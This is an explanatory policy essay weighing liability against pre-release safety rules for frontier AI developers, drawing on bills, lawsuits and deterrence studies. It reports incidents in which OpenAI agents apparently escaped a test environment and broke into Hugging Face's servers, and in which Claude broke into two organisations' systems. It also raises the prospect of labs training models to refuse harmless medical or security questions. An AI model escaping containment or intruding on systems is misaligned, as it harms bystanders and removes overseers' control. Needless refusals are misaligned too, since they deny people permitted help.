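Claimants have done better when an AI system gave false information on a company's behalf. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada after its chatbot misinformed a grieving customer about discounted fares. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. Neither claimant needed a new AI law. But Air Canada was a deployer, and Google was publishing the summaries in its own search results, so we can't infer much from these rulings about the liability of a developer whose model harms a stranger during a test.

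#### The British view

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges, lawyers and industry experts, published a legal statement on harm from AI that reaches a conclusion similar to Bessent's, in more detail. The taskforce concluded that English law can generally handle such harm without a special liability regime, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026).

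An AI system cannot be liable under English law, so a court must find a person or company that is. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes. For example, if an AI system underestimates Christmas demand and costs a retailer millions in sales, the retailer's contract with its supplier will usually determine who bears the loss. Someone without a contract, such as a patient whose doctor relied on a mistaken AI diagnosis, would normally have to prove negligence. The court would ask whether the company had tested the system adequately, installed safeguards and monitored the risks, and whether the harm was foreseeable.

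Strict liability would rarely help. Britain's 1987 product liability law probably covers an AI-enabled fridge but not AI software sold alone, while the revised EU directive covers both. English courts also rarely award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so a company whose staff spent a week investigating an AI break-in might recover little.

The taskforce makes a good case that English courts can find someone liable, but developers may not pay enough to change their decisions. Claimants who must prove negligence will often fail, so the lab in the running example could still find it cheaper to skip the tests.

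Courts can adapt the law as real harms occur, while legislators have to guess which harms to prepare for. This advantage is a reason to keep liability, but not to reject safety rules. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports holding AI companies liable but objects when Sacks and others use liability as an argument against regulation. He thinks liability will achieve little without rules suited to AI.

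### Why some people want less liability

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, agrees that liability law already applies to AI developers. But he argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) that it is a poor way to govern frontier development.

Ball's first objection is that, without legislation, judges and juries with no particular expertise in AI would decide what counts as reasonable care, in whichever cases happened to reach trial. Most cases settle or end in dismissal, so they set no precedent, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. He fears that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months while it competes with China.

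Juries may well judge technical design poorly, but that is mainly an argument against negligence and design-defect claims, not against the kind of strict liability that applies to blasting.

Litigation is also expensive. Ball reports that only about half of the money paid out in these cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. In the 1980s, makers of aircraft and sports equipment, day-care providers and towns struggled to buy insurance because of uncertainty about liability.

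Ball's main concern is liability for misuse by customers. If someone commits fraud by telephone, the victims can't sue the phone company. A power company may be liable if its lines start a fire, but not if a criminal uses its electricity. Ball thinks AI will become a similar foundation for the rest of the economy. He imagines that humans were as unintelligent as apes until someone found a spring whose water gave them full human intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything that people later did with their intelligence, nobody could afford to sell the water.

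But AI developers have more control than the water seller. A phone company carries whatever its customers say, whereas an AI model generates its own answers, and its developer can train it to refuse some requests. The developer of a closed model can also monitor use and close accounts. The comparison with a phone company is stronger for open-weight models. Ball warns that almost any liability rule would in practice amount to strict liability for open models, since a claimant could always argue that a closed model would have been safer.

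Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built using models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If a business used Manus in a way that harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company for an American to sue, even if it had done little to cause the harm.

The threat of a ruinous judgment can also favour the largest firms. Alphabet could survive a judgment that would bankrupt a smaller developer, and it can absorb the cost of a long trial, which might put a start-up out of business even if the start-up won. But after a big enough disaster, the smaller developer would be judgment-proof, so it would pay for less of the harm than Alphabet would.

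### Ball's certification scheme

Ball would let developers earn protection from some lawsuits by submitting to private oversight. The scheme would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a government commission, which licenses private organisations to set safety and security standards. They must be technically competent and independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of these certifiers, which audits it once a year.
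3. While the developer is certified, nobody can sue it in tort (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence) for harm that results from other people's misuse of its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier finds that it has broken the standards and withdraws the certificate.
5. The commission regularly reviews the certifiers and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations. All of that certifier's clients then lose their protection.

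Ball hopes several certifiers would compete to find cheaper and better ways to check safety, perhaps with AI tools. Some could specialise in open models or small start-ups. Developers that preferred to risk lawsuits could choose not to be certified.

The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball wrote in 2025 that if a model escaped from a secure test at OpenAI and began defrauding strangers, OpenAI should probably be liable. Hugging Face could therefore still sue under his scheme. Ball also suggests that a legislature could limit the full protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. For larger harms, the law could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims try to prove otherwise, or it could offer no protection.

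#### Would a lab choose to take part?

That depends on how much the lab expects to pay without the certificate. Suppose a customer's misuse would cause all the harm in the running example, and the certifier requires the $100 million tests. A certified lab pays for the tests and owes nothing for the harm. An uncertified lab can test or not, whichever is cheaper.

| Share borne without a certificate | Lowest expected cost without a certificate | Cost with a certificate | Cheaper choice for the lab |
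|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $140 million, with the tests | $100 million | Get certified |
| 62.5% | $125 million, with or without the tests | $100 million | Get certified |
| 50% | $100 million, without the tests | $100 million | No difference |
| 25% | $50 million, without the tests | $100 million | Stay uncertified |

The lab gets certified only if it expects to bear more than half of the harm. If its share is between 50% and 62.5%, the safe harbour leads it to run tests that it would otherwise skip. Above 62.5%, the lab would have run the tests anyway, and the safe harbour only shifts its share of the remaining $40 million of expected harm onto victims. A lab that bears a quarter of the harm doesn't get certified and doesn't test.

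A safe harbour therefore works only if courts are fairly tough on developers that lack one. Ball also expects certification to help labs win cautious corporate customers, which could be worth more to them than avoiding a fine. In the last row of the table, certification would have to bring in more than $50 million to change the lab's choice.

### The RISE Act and state laws

Senator Cynthia Lummis would trade immunity for disclosure. Her RISE Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), concerns professionals such as doctors and lawyers who use AI in their work for clients. If the AI makes an error, the developer would be immune from civil liability as long as it had

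- published a model card, which describes the model's training data, test results, limits and safeguards
- published the model's specification, including its default instructions, and left out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, with a written reason for each omission
- told professionals clearly about the model's known failures and which uses suit it.

The developer would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the model fails. If it missed the deadline and the delay caused harm, it would lose its immunity for that harm. The bill would not protect developers that were reckless or committed fraud, but it would override state laws that allow other claims.

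This makes some sense, because a doctor who knows a model's weaknesses can check its advice before a patient relies on it. But the bill requires developers to describe their models accurately, not to make them safe. If a careful doctor missed an AI error that harmed a patient, the patient could not recover damages from either the doctor or the developer.

States have considered schemes closer to Ball's. The nonprofit Fathom turned his idea into model legislation and backed California's SB 813, which would have shielded developers from tort claims if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation. The bill failed in 2026, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026).

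Connecticut has gone furthest. In spring 2026 it passed a law setting up a pilot programme with up to five certifiers. Their approval would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors.

OpenAI backed the Illinois bill to limit liability, but it also endorsed SB 315, the Illinois law that makes audits compulsory, as did Anthropic. Both endorsed it before the legislature passed it in May (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

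### Bystanders and lenient certifiers

Contracts are a good way to divide risk between companies that can negotiate. A deployer can pay more for a promise of compensation, or accept a lower price and do its own checks on the model. But bystanders have no chance to negotiate, as when OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's servers without permission, or when the Philadelphia police received false tips. A lab can require its customers to carry insurance that would pay bystanders, though a criminal who misuses a model is unlikely to have any.

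Under Ball's scheme, the victims of that criminal could not sue a certified lab for ordinary carelessness, even if that carelessness had made the crime possible. They would have to prove gross negligence, recklessness or deceit. In a negligence case today, a developer can show that it followed industry standards, but the jury may decide that the standards were too low. A safe harbour would make the certifier's judgment final in most cases. Connecticut's approach seems fairer to victims, because a court can consider the certificate without having to accept it.

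Weil doubts that certifiers would be strict. Developers would choose and pay them, so a certifier that failed too many labs would lose business. Banks that issued risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis could likewise shop around among credit-rating agencies for the best rating. A toaster manufacturer also pays for its products' safety tests, but its customers want the tests to be honest because they are the ones who might get hurt. Customers of frontier AI have less reason to insist on honest tests, because much of the danger falls on people who never buy it.

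Ball anticipates this problem and suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies. He also argues that labs would have a reason to avoid a lenient certifier, because if one of its clients caused a disaster, the certifier could lose its licence and its other clients would lose their protection. But if most leading labs used the same certifier, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, since that would expose all of them to lawsuits at once. Weil adds that the commission would need enough expertise to overrule the certifiers' technical judgments, and that if the government had that expertise, it would have less need for private certifiers.

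He would have insurers check the labs instead, since their own money is at stake, though he concedes this would not work for the most extreme disasters. Alternatively, the commission could assign certifiers to labs at random and pay them from a common fund. Certifiers would then have no reason to please the labs, but this would also end the competition for clients that Ball expects to improve their methods.

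## The case for safety rules before release

Ball's certification scheme is voluntary, and a lab that expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm it causes would decline to join. Under a safety rule, the lab in the running example would have to run the $100 million tests before releasing its model, whether or not they saved it money.

Supporters of such rules think payment after harm should not be the main way to deal with rare, very large disasters. Even if the lab in the example skips the tests, it has a 99% chance of avoiding the disaster. Most labs that took the same risk would therefore never pay anything, and a lab that did cause the disaster could not cover the damage. Compensation also comes too late for the people who died.

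### Shavell's four conditions

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice between the two depends on four things:

- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether it might escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

Labs know more about their models than regulators do, which is a reason to prefer liability to rules. A lab has its own test results and the engineers who built the model, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, has a budget of $15 million a year. A regulator that misjudges a risk can require the wrong precaution. If the $100 million tests cut the chance of disaster only from 1% to 0.8%, they would prevent $40 million of expected harm, so a rule requiring them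 would waste $60 million. A lab that had to pay for all the harm would skip those tests and look for better ones.

But a lab may not know much either. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. If that is right, OpenAI had better information than any regulator and did not use it.

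One argument for safety rules is that a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. Anthropic told investors in November that an AI catastrophe might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A rule can influence even a lab with few assets, because a lab that breaks it can't release its model. Suppose the release in the running example is worth $130 million before the cost of testing. A lab that bears a quarter of the harm expects to gain $80 million if it skips the tests and $20 million if it runs them. If the government blocks untested models, the lab gains nothing by skipping the tests, so it runs them and expects to gain $20 million.

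Rules also have an advantage over liability because a developer that causes harm may never be sued. Two organisations did not know that Claude had broken into their systems until Anthropic told them. People who fell ill in an epidemic might never learn that someone had used a model to design the virus. An inspector can find out that a lab skipped a required test even if no victim ever knows who caused the harm.

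Liability usually costs less to run than regulation. Shavell (2012) points out that courts examine a company's care only after someone gets hurt, while regulators also have to check companies that never hurt anyone. This saving matters less when only a few companies build frontier models. One proposal in Congress would raise CAISI's budget to $100 million a year. The tests in the running example prevent $60 million more harm than they cost, so that budget would pay for itself if it led labs to run such tests before two releases a year. This calculation excludes the cost of delaying useful models, which could be much larger.

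Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. An AI system that could help someone make a biological weapon fits that description. Direct constraints are unnecessary for a chatbot that misquotes an air fare, because the customer knows whom to sue and the airline can pay.

### California moves from payment to disclosure

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, combined rules before release with payment afterwards. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and others likely to perform similarly. The bill required developers to secure a model against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, unless they could reasonably rule out certain hazardous abilities.

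*The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) describes the bill's penalties as of May 2024. A court could order a developer to stop if a violation put the public in imminent danger. If a violation caused harm, the court could award compensation and punitive damages or order a shutdown. The bill also included civil penalties of up to 10% of the model's training cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $600 million to train, 10% is $60 million. If the lab in the running example were certain to pay that for skipping the tests, the penalty would equal the money it saved.

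Weil thought the bill was too mild, because it made developers liable only if they failed to take the precautions it listed. He wanted strict liability and insurance requirements that increased with a model's dangerous abilities. He also wanted penalties to depend on a model's risk, since a model that is cheap to train can still be dangerous.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, quote Wiener describing SB 1047 as "more of a liability-focused bill" and SB 53 as "more focused on transparency".

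They welcome the change, partly because incident reports would give regulators and insurers data they now lack. But a lab can publish a frank account of a model's dangers and then release the model. Illinois has since added mandatory audits, which at least let an outsider check the lab's account.

### Federal proposals to stop a release

The main House proposal began as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every large frontier developer would have to publish and follow a safety plan, submit to audits and hire a private verifier licensed by CAISI. The verifier would judge whether the plan reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, explains that if the verifier found a model too dangerous to release,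 a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The article supports the draft but concedes that the necessary tests do not exist yet.

On July 23, 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of this draft. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by BillTrack50.

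Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating another bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block unsafe models and let developers challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether victims could sue a developer that broke this duty.

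Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Cantwell wants the government to have a larger role in reviewing models than the three Senate negotiators have planned.

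Anthropic has written a bill too, and had a recent reason to want clear limits on the government's power. In summer 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models, after a rushed series of phone calls between officials and company executives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI described the controls as a de facto licensing regime and called for federal legislation.

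Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

| Proposal | Who checks the developer | Who could stop a model | When |
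|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Private verifiers with a government licence | A court, if an attorney general asks | A verifier finds the model too dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft | Still under negotiation | The government, subject to a court challenge | The government judges the model unsafe |
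| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators that register but need no licence | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |

Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft AI safety bill when Politico published it in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that they considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic said the part that would override state laws was not precise enough, and promised to rewrite only that part.

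The draft also looks narrower than the policy framework Anthropic published in June. That framework would let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, and would fine developers in proportion to their global revenue. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework listed AI that speeds up AI development as a fourth catastrophic risk.

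The word "imminent" may matter more than the numerical thresholds. The $20 billion disaster in the running example exceeds the $1 billion threshold, but a judge might not call a 1% chance imminent. In that case, neither Anthropic's draft nor the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would stop the release, even though liability is worst at handling small chances of enormous losses. Roll Call reports that the Great American AI Act draft instead defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one. A 1% chance of $20 billion in damage could well count as material.

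A rule's effect also depends on the agency that enforces it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block their release. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would do little to delay releases if CAISI had too few staff.

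### Asking a court to stop development

Rather than wait for Congress, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They are not asking for compensation, because nobody would be left to receive it after human extinction, the harm they fear most.

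The nonprofits argue that frontier development is an unfair business practice and a public nuisance. Much of their evidence comes from the companies, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". California law lets private plaintiffs bring such a case only if they have lost money or property, so the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers.

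Even if the plaintiffs win, a judge without a regulator's staff or technical expertise would have to decide what would make it safe to resume. The order would also bind only five companies, and their competitors in China could carry on.

State governments have asked for narrower orders. Florida wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The request may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI was already under pressure over Hugging Face.

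### Can rules keep up?

Amodei himself says AI is advancing "at a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A law that lists today's dangers may miss new ones. The Great American AI Act draft tries to avoid this by letting the Secretary of Commerce update key definitions and by relying on private verifiers, which the draft's sponsors expect to adapt faster than a federal agency.

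Liability can cover dangers that no rule anticipated. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk by the right amount on its own, so using both is generally better. Regulators lack information, and companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay.

In the running example, a lab could run the required tests and still release a model whose remaining $40 million of expected harm exceeds the $30 million the release is worth after testing, just as it could under negligence. The lab would hold the model back only if it bore more than 75% of the remaining harm, or if the regulator could block a model that had completed the required tests.

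Schwartzstein and Shleifer partly disagree, arguing that meeting safety standards should sometimes reduce or remove a company's liability when an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the company. This supports a safe harbour like Ball's, but only if the standards are good enough to replace the courts' judgment. It seems too early to give up liability for frontier models, because their verifiers do not yet have the tests they need. The Great American AI Act draft would keep product liability claims.

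Rules can also make lawsuits easier to win. In many American states, breaking a safety law without a good excuse counts as negligence in itself if the law was meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm. In other states, a jury can treat the breach as evidence of negligence. Suppose a law had required labs to cut a test environment off from the internet before they resumed a hacking test, and OpenAI had not done so on July 7. Hugging Face would still have had to prove that this failure caused the break-in, but it would not have needed experts to show what a careful lab would have done.

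A law aimed only at catastrophes might not help it in this way. OpenAI could argue that a rule against billion-dollar disasters was never meant to protect a company that lost some data and staff time. Lawmakers who want a containment rule to help the victims of smaller break-ins would need to say so in the statute.

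## Do firms take more care when they must pay for harm?

Supporters of strict liability and defenders of existing law expect developers to be more careful when they have to pay for the harm they cause. Supporters of safety rules expect the threat of payment to have less effect. Nobody has measured this effect on AI developers, but economists have measured it for hospitals, employers, polluters and drivers. In several of the best-known studies, harm was between 5% and about 20% higher when people or companies had less to pay. Other studies found no effect, and a few found that accidents fell.

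Most of these researchers looked for a change in the law that affected some people and not others, then compared how much each group's behaviour changed. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between their changes is the effect of the law.

### Hospitals

Much of the evidence comes from American medicine, where every state has changed its malpractice rules at some point since 1980.

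Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but their spouses and children can. In a civilian hospital, all of them can sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to study how doctors treat patients who cannot sue. They compared the treatment of service members on and off base, and made the same comparison for family members to account for other differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also used the closure of 15 military hospitals, which pushed many patients into civilian care.

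The sample covered about 2.45 million hospital stays between 2003 and 2013. Patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less care, measured by cost. They also had 22% less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients were more likely to die or to return to hospital. But service members are healthier than most patients, and fewer than one patient in 100 died within a year, so a small increase in deaths would have been easy to miss. Military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to earn a salary, so they may gain less from ordering extra tests.

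*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after states capped the damages that malpractice victims could get for pain and suffering. Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas adopted such caps between 2003 and 2005, and an earlier version of the study compared them with 26 states that had no new cap. Injuries rose by 10% to 15%, but deaths did not rise, according to a review by the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom in Jotwell, an online law journal. The increase was gradual, which might be why studies that looked only at the first years after a cap had missed it.

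Zabinski and Black used hospital billing records to count injuries, though these records leave many out, and they concede that some other change in the five states could have caused the increase. Relias Media, a medical publisher, reported that the increase included errors that often lead to lawsuits, such as leaving an object inside a patient, and others that rarely do, such as bloodstream infections from a catheter. Fear of lawsuits alone would mainly affect the first kind. The researchers think hospitals gradually stopped reinforcing their standards of care, which would affect both.

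The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. A doctor orders tests for one patient at a time, so she can order fewer for a patient who cannot sue. But a military hospital also treats family members who can sue, and it cannot easily use separate infection-control routines for them and for service members. Frakes and Gruber's comparison would therefore miss most of the effect of liability on precautions that protect everyone in the building. Isolating a lab's test environment is that kind of precaution, so the evidence from damage caps seems a closer precedent for AI.

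The caps' large effect is still surprising. Engstrom notes that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that a doctor's insurance premium typically doesn't depend on her own claims record. *Who Pays for Medical Errors?* (Mello, Studdert and colleagues, 2007) examined 465 hospital injuries and found that hospitals bore only 22% of the costs, close to the share borne by the less careful lab in the running example. If hospitals respond to liability even when they bear so little of the cost, labs might too. But Engstrom adds that doctors seem to react to their perceived risk of being sued, which may not match the real risk.

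Most other medical studies did not find that reducing liability harmed patients. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce the amount of care without generally making patients worse off. They warn that a study can find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members would benefit from lower liability, funded the review, but this doesn't make the underlying studies wrong.

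In a study covered by the review, Frakes and Jena found that when states held doctors to a higher standard, complications fell in areas where care had been poor but not where it was already good. Courts have not settled on a standard of care for frontier AI labs, so a negligence rule may not yet push careless labs to improve in the same way.

The review also covers limits on joint liability, the rule that lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of several defendants. After states limited it, six of nine findings on the quality of maternity care showed an improvement and three showed no clear change. Doctors may have become more careful once a wealthy hospital could no longer be made to pay for their mistakes. The ARCH Act would instead impose joint liability on frontier developers, which might weaken the link between how careful a developer is and how much it pays.

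### Employers and polluters

Doctors and drivers decide alone, or nearly so. For companies, the best evidence comes from workplaces and industrial pollution.

Workers' compensation makes American employers pay for injuries at work even when the employer was not careless. Employers usually buy insurance for this, and a large employer's premium rises if its workers get hurt more often. *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1989) combined a 1982 household survey with federal records of deaths at work to examine how death rates varied with the benefits employers had to fund. It estimated that without workers' compensation, the rate of deaths at work would be more than 20% higher. Workers might take less care if they know they will receive benefits, but employers' stronger incentive to prevent injuries seems to have outweighed this.

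The estimate's main weakness is that nobody observed a country without benefits, so Viscusi and Moore had to project from places with lower benefits. Places with generous benefits could also have had safer workplaces for other reasons, such as stronger unions, and a comparison between places cannot fully rule that out.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, made a sharper comparison. Under federal law, companies that own or run a contaminated site must pay to clean it up, whether or not they were careless. If a subsidiary could not pay, courts in some parts of the country were quite willing to make its parent company pay instead, while courts elsewhere were stricter about when a parent had to pay. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that parents everywhere would be liable only if they had run the polluting facility themselves or abused the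 corporate form. The ruling gave parents new protection where courts had been quite willing to make them pay, and changed little where courts were already stricter.

Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from liability increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9% compared with the rest. They did not produce more, but Akey and Appel found evidence that they invested less in technology to reduce pollution, which suggests that they took less care. The effect varied with the risk of insolvency and with how companies paid their executives.

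Plants report their own emissions, and more emissions do not always mean more illness. Even so, this may be the most useful study for AI, because companies were deciding how much to spend on protecting strangers. The subsidiary still had to pay for the clean-up by law, but whether a richer parent company could also be made to pay changed. A developer could protect its own assets in the same way by releasing its riskiest models through a small subsidiary, unless the law made the developer liable too.

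Companies seem to have responded to strict liability for workplace injuries and contaminated sites. The studies of these two cases give some reason to expect labs to take more care if they pay for more harm. But neither study compared strict liability with negligence, so they give no direct evidence on whether Weil's rule would achieve more than a well-enforced duty to take reasonable care.

### Drivers

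Starting in the 1970s, many American states passed no-fault laws for car accidents. Under these laws, an injured driver claims from her own insurer and can sue the driver who hit her only if her injuries are serious enough. Careless drivers therefore face less risk of being sued.

Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They estimated that by reducing drivers' liability, no-fault laws increased traffic deaths by about 6%. They also found that insurance made drivers less careful, which counts against making it compulsory.

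The size of the effect is uncertain. NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, which summarises an earlier version of the research, put it at about 10%. Engstrom counts nearly a dozen attempts to answer the question. Some researchers found a marked increase in deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, where no-fault laws went furthest, while others found no effect in American states. Drivers also risk their own lives when they speed, so the threat of a lawsuit may matter less to them than to a company whose mistakes mostly hurt other people.

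### When accidents fell after liability did

In 1994 Congress gave the makers of small aircraft immunity from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6% when the manufacturer's liability ended. This suggests that liability does not always make products safer.

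They attribute this to changes in how pilots and owners behaved once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer after a crash. Owners seem to have flown a little less and avoided some riskier flights. As Tabarrok points out in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), the manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them. The study can therefore isolate users' behaviour, but it cannot show whether liability makes manufacturers design safer planes.

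The result is a useful warning about deployers, because a business that can recover its losses from the developer has less reason to check what an AI agent is doing in its systems. The result has little bearing on Hugging Face, which never used the product and had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, so it could not have made them safer by taking more care.

Liability can also raise accident rates by making new products expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that liability costs for small aircraft rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new planes by 90%. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised accident rates by 25% to 35%.

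A much broader study by Rubin and Shepherd also supports less liability. They compared American states that limited lawsuits between 1981 and 2000 with those that did not, and associated the reforms with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding traffic deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper. But one of the reforms, which lets courts take account of a victim's other sources of compensation, was associated with more deaths. States also chose when to pass these reforms, and most accidental deaths never lead to a lawsuit, so it is hard to be confident that the reforms caused the whole fall.

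#### Does product liability add anything?

Shavell, who analysed the judgment-proof problem, is also one of the best-known sceptics about product liability. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that liability may add little to the safety of many widely sold products, because customers avoid products that have a reputation for hurting people and regulators already set safety standards. The few statistical studies of such products found little sign that liability had made them safer. Like Ball, Polinsky and Shavell also object to the high cost of litigation.

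Two law professors, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), replied that this was a sweeping conclusion to draw from so little evidence. They also thought the economists had left out an important benefit of lawsuits, that victims can hold the company that wronged them to account. Polinsky and Shavell stood by their scepticism. Their argument requires only that liability improve safety too little to justify its cost.

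The economists' argument applies to some AI products better than others. If a chatbot gives a company's employees bad advice, the company can switch to a competitor. But neither of the argument's two conditions holds when a model breaks into a stranger's servers. The stranger is not a customer, and no American law in force in 2026 set a containment standard that a regulator could enforce before the harm happened. OpenAI still faced market pressure, but only because the incident became public.

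Polinsky and Shavell's case against adding liability would become stronger if Congress passed strong safety rules for frontier models. Citing their work to support relying on existing law alone is therefore risky, because they assume that regulation already prevents much of the harm.

### More care, or just more spending?

A hospital that fears lawsuits may prevent more injuries, or it may order tests that help nobody. Both look like extra care in its accounts, so researchers have to measure harm as well as precautions to tell them apart.

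| Study | Who had less to pay | What they or others did | What happened to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frakes and Gruber | Military hospitals treating service members | 22% less diagnostic testing | No measurable increase |
| Zabinski and Black | Doctors and hospitals | Not measured directly | 10–15% more preventable injuries |
| Viscusi and Moore | Employers, in a projection | Not measured directly | Over 20% more deaths |
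| Akey and Appel | Parent companies | Subsidiaries invested less in cutting pollution | 5–9% more toxic emissions |
| Cohen and Dehejia | Drivers | Not measured directly | About 6% more deaths |
| Helland and Tabarrok | Makers of older aircraft | Owners flew less and more safely | About 13.6% fewer accidents |

Only Akey and Appel could trace the effect from lower liability to less prevention and then to more pollution. Frakes and Gruber found the clearest case of spending with no visible benefit. Doctors order extra tests partly because patients can easily point to a missing test in court but rarely sue over an unnecessary one.

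Labs could respond in a similar way. A developer worried about lawsuits might run many familiar evaluations because they would impress a jury, and neglect a danger that no jury would have asked about. It might also train its models to refuse harmless medical or security questions. If a regulator only counted tests, both careful and defensive labs would seem to have improved.

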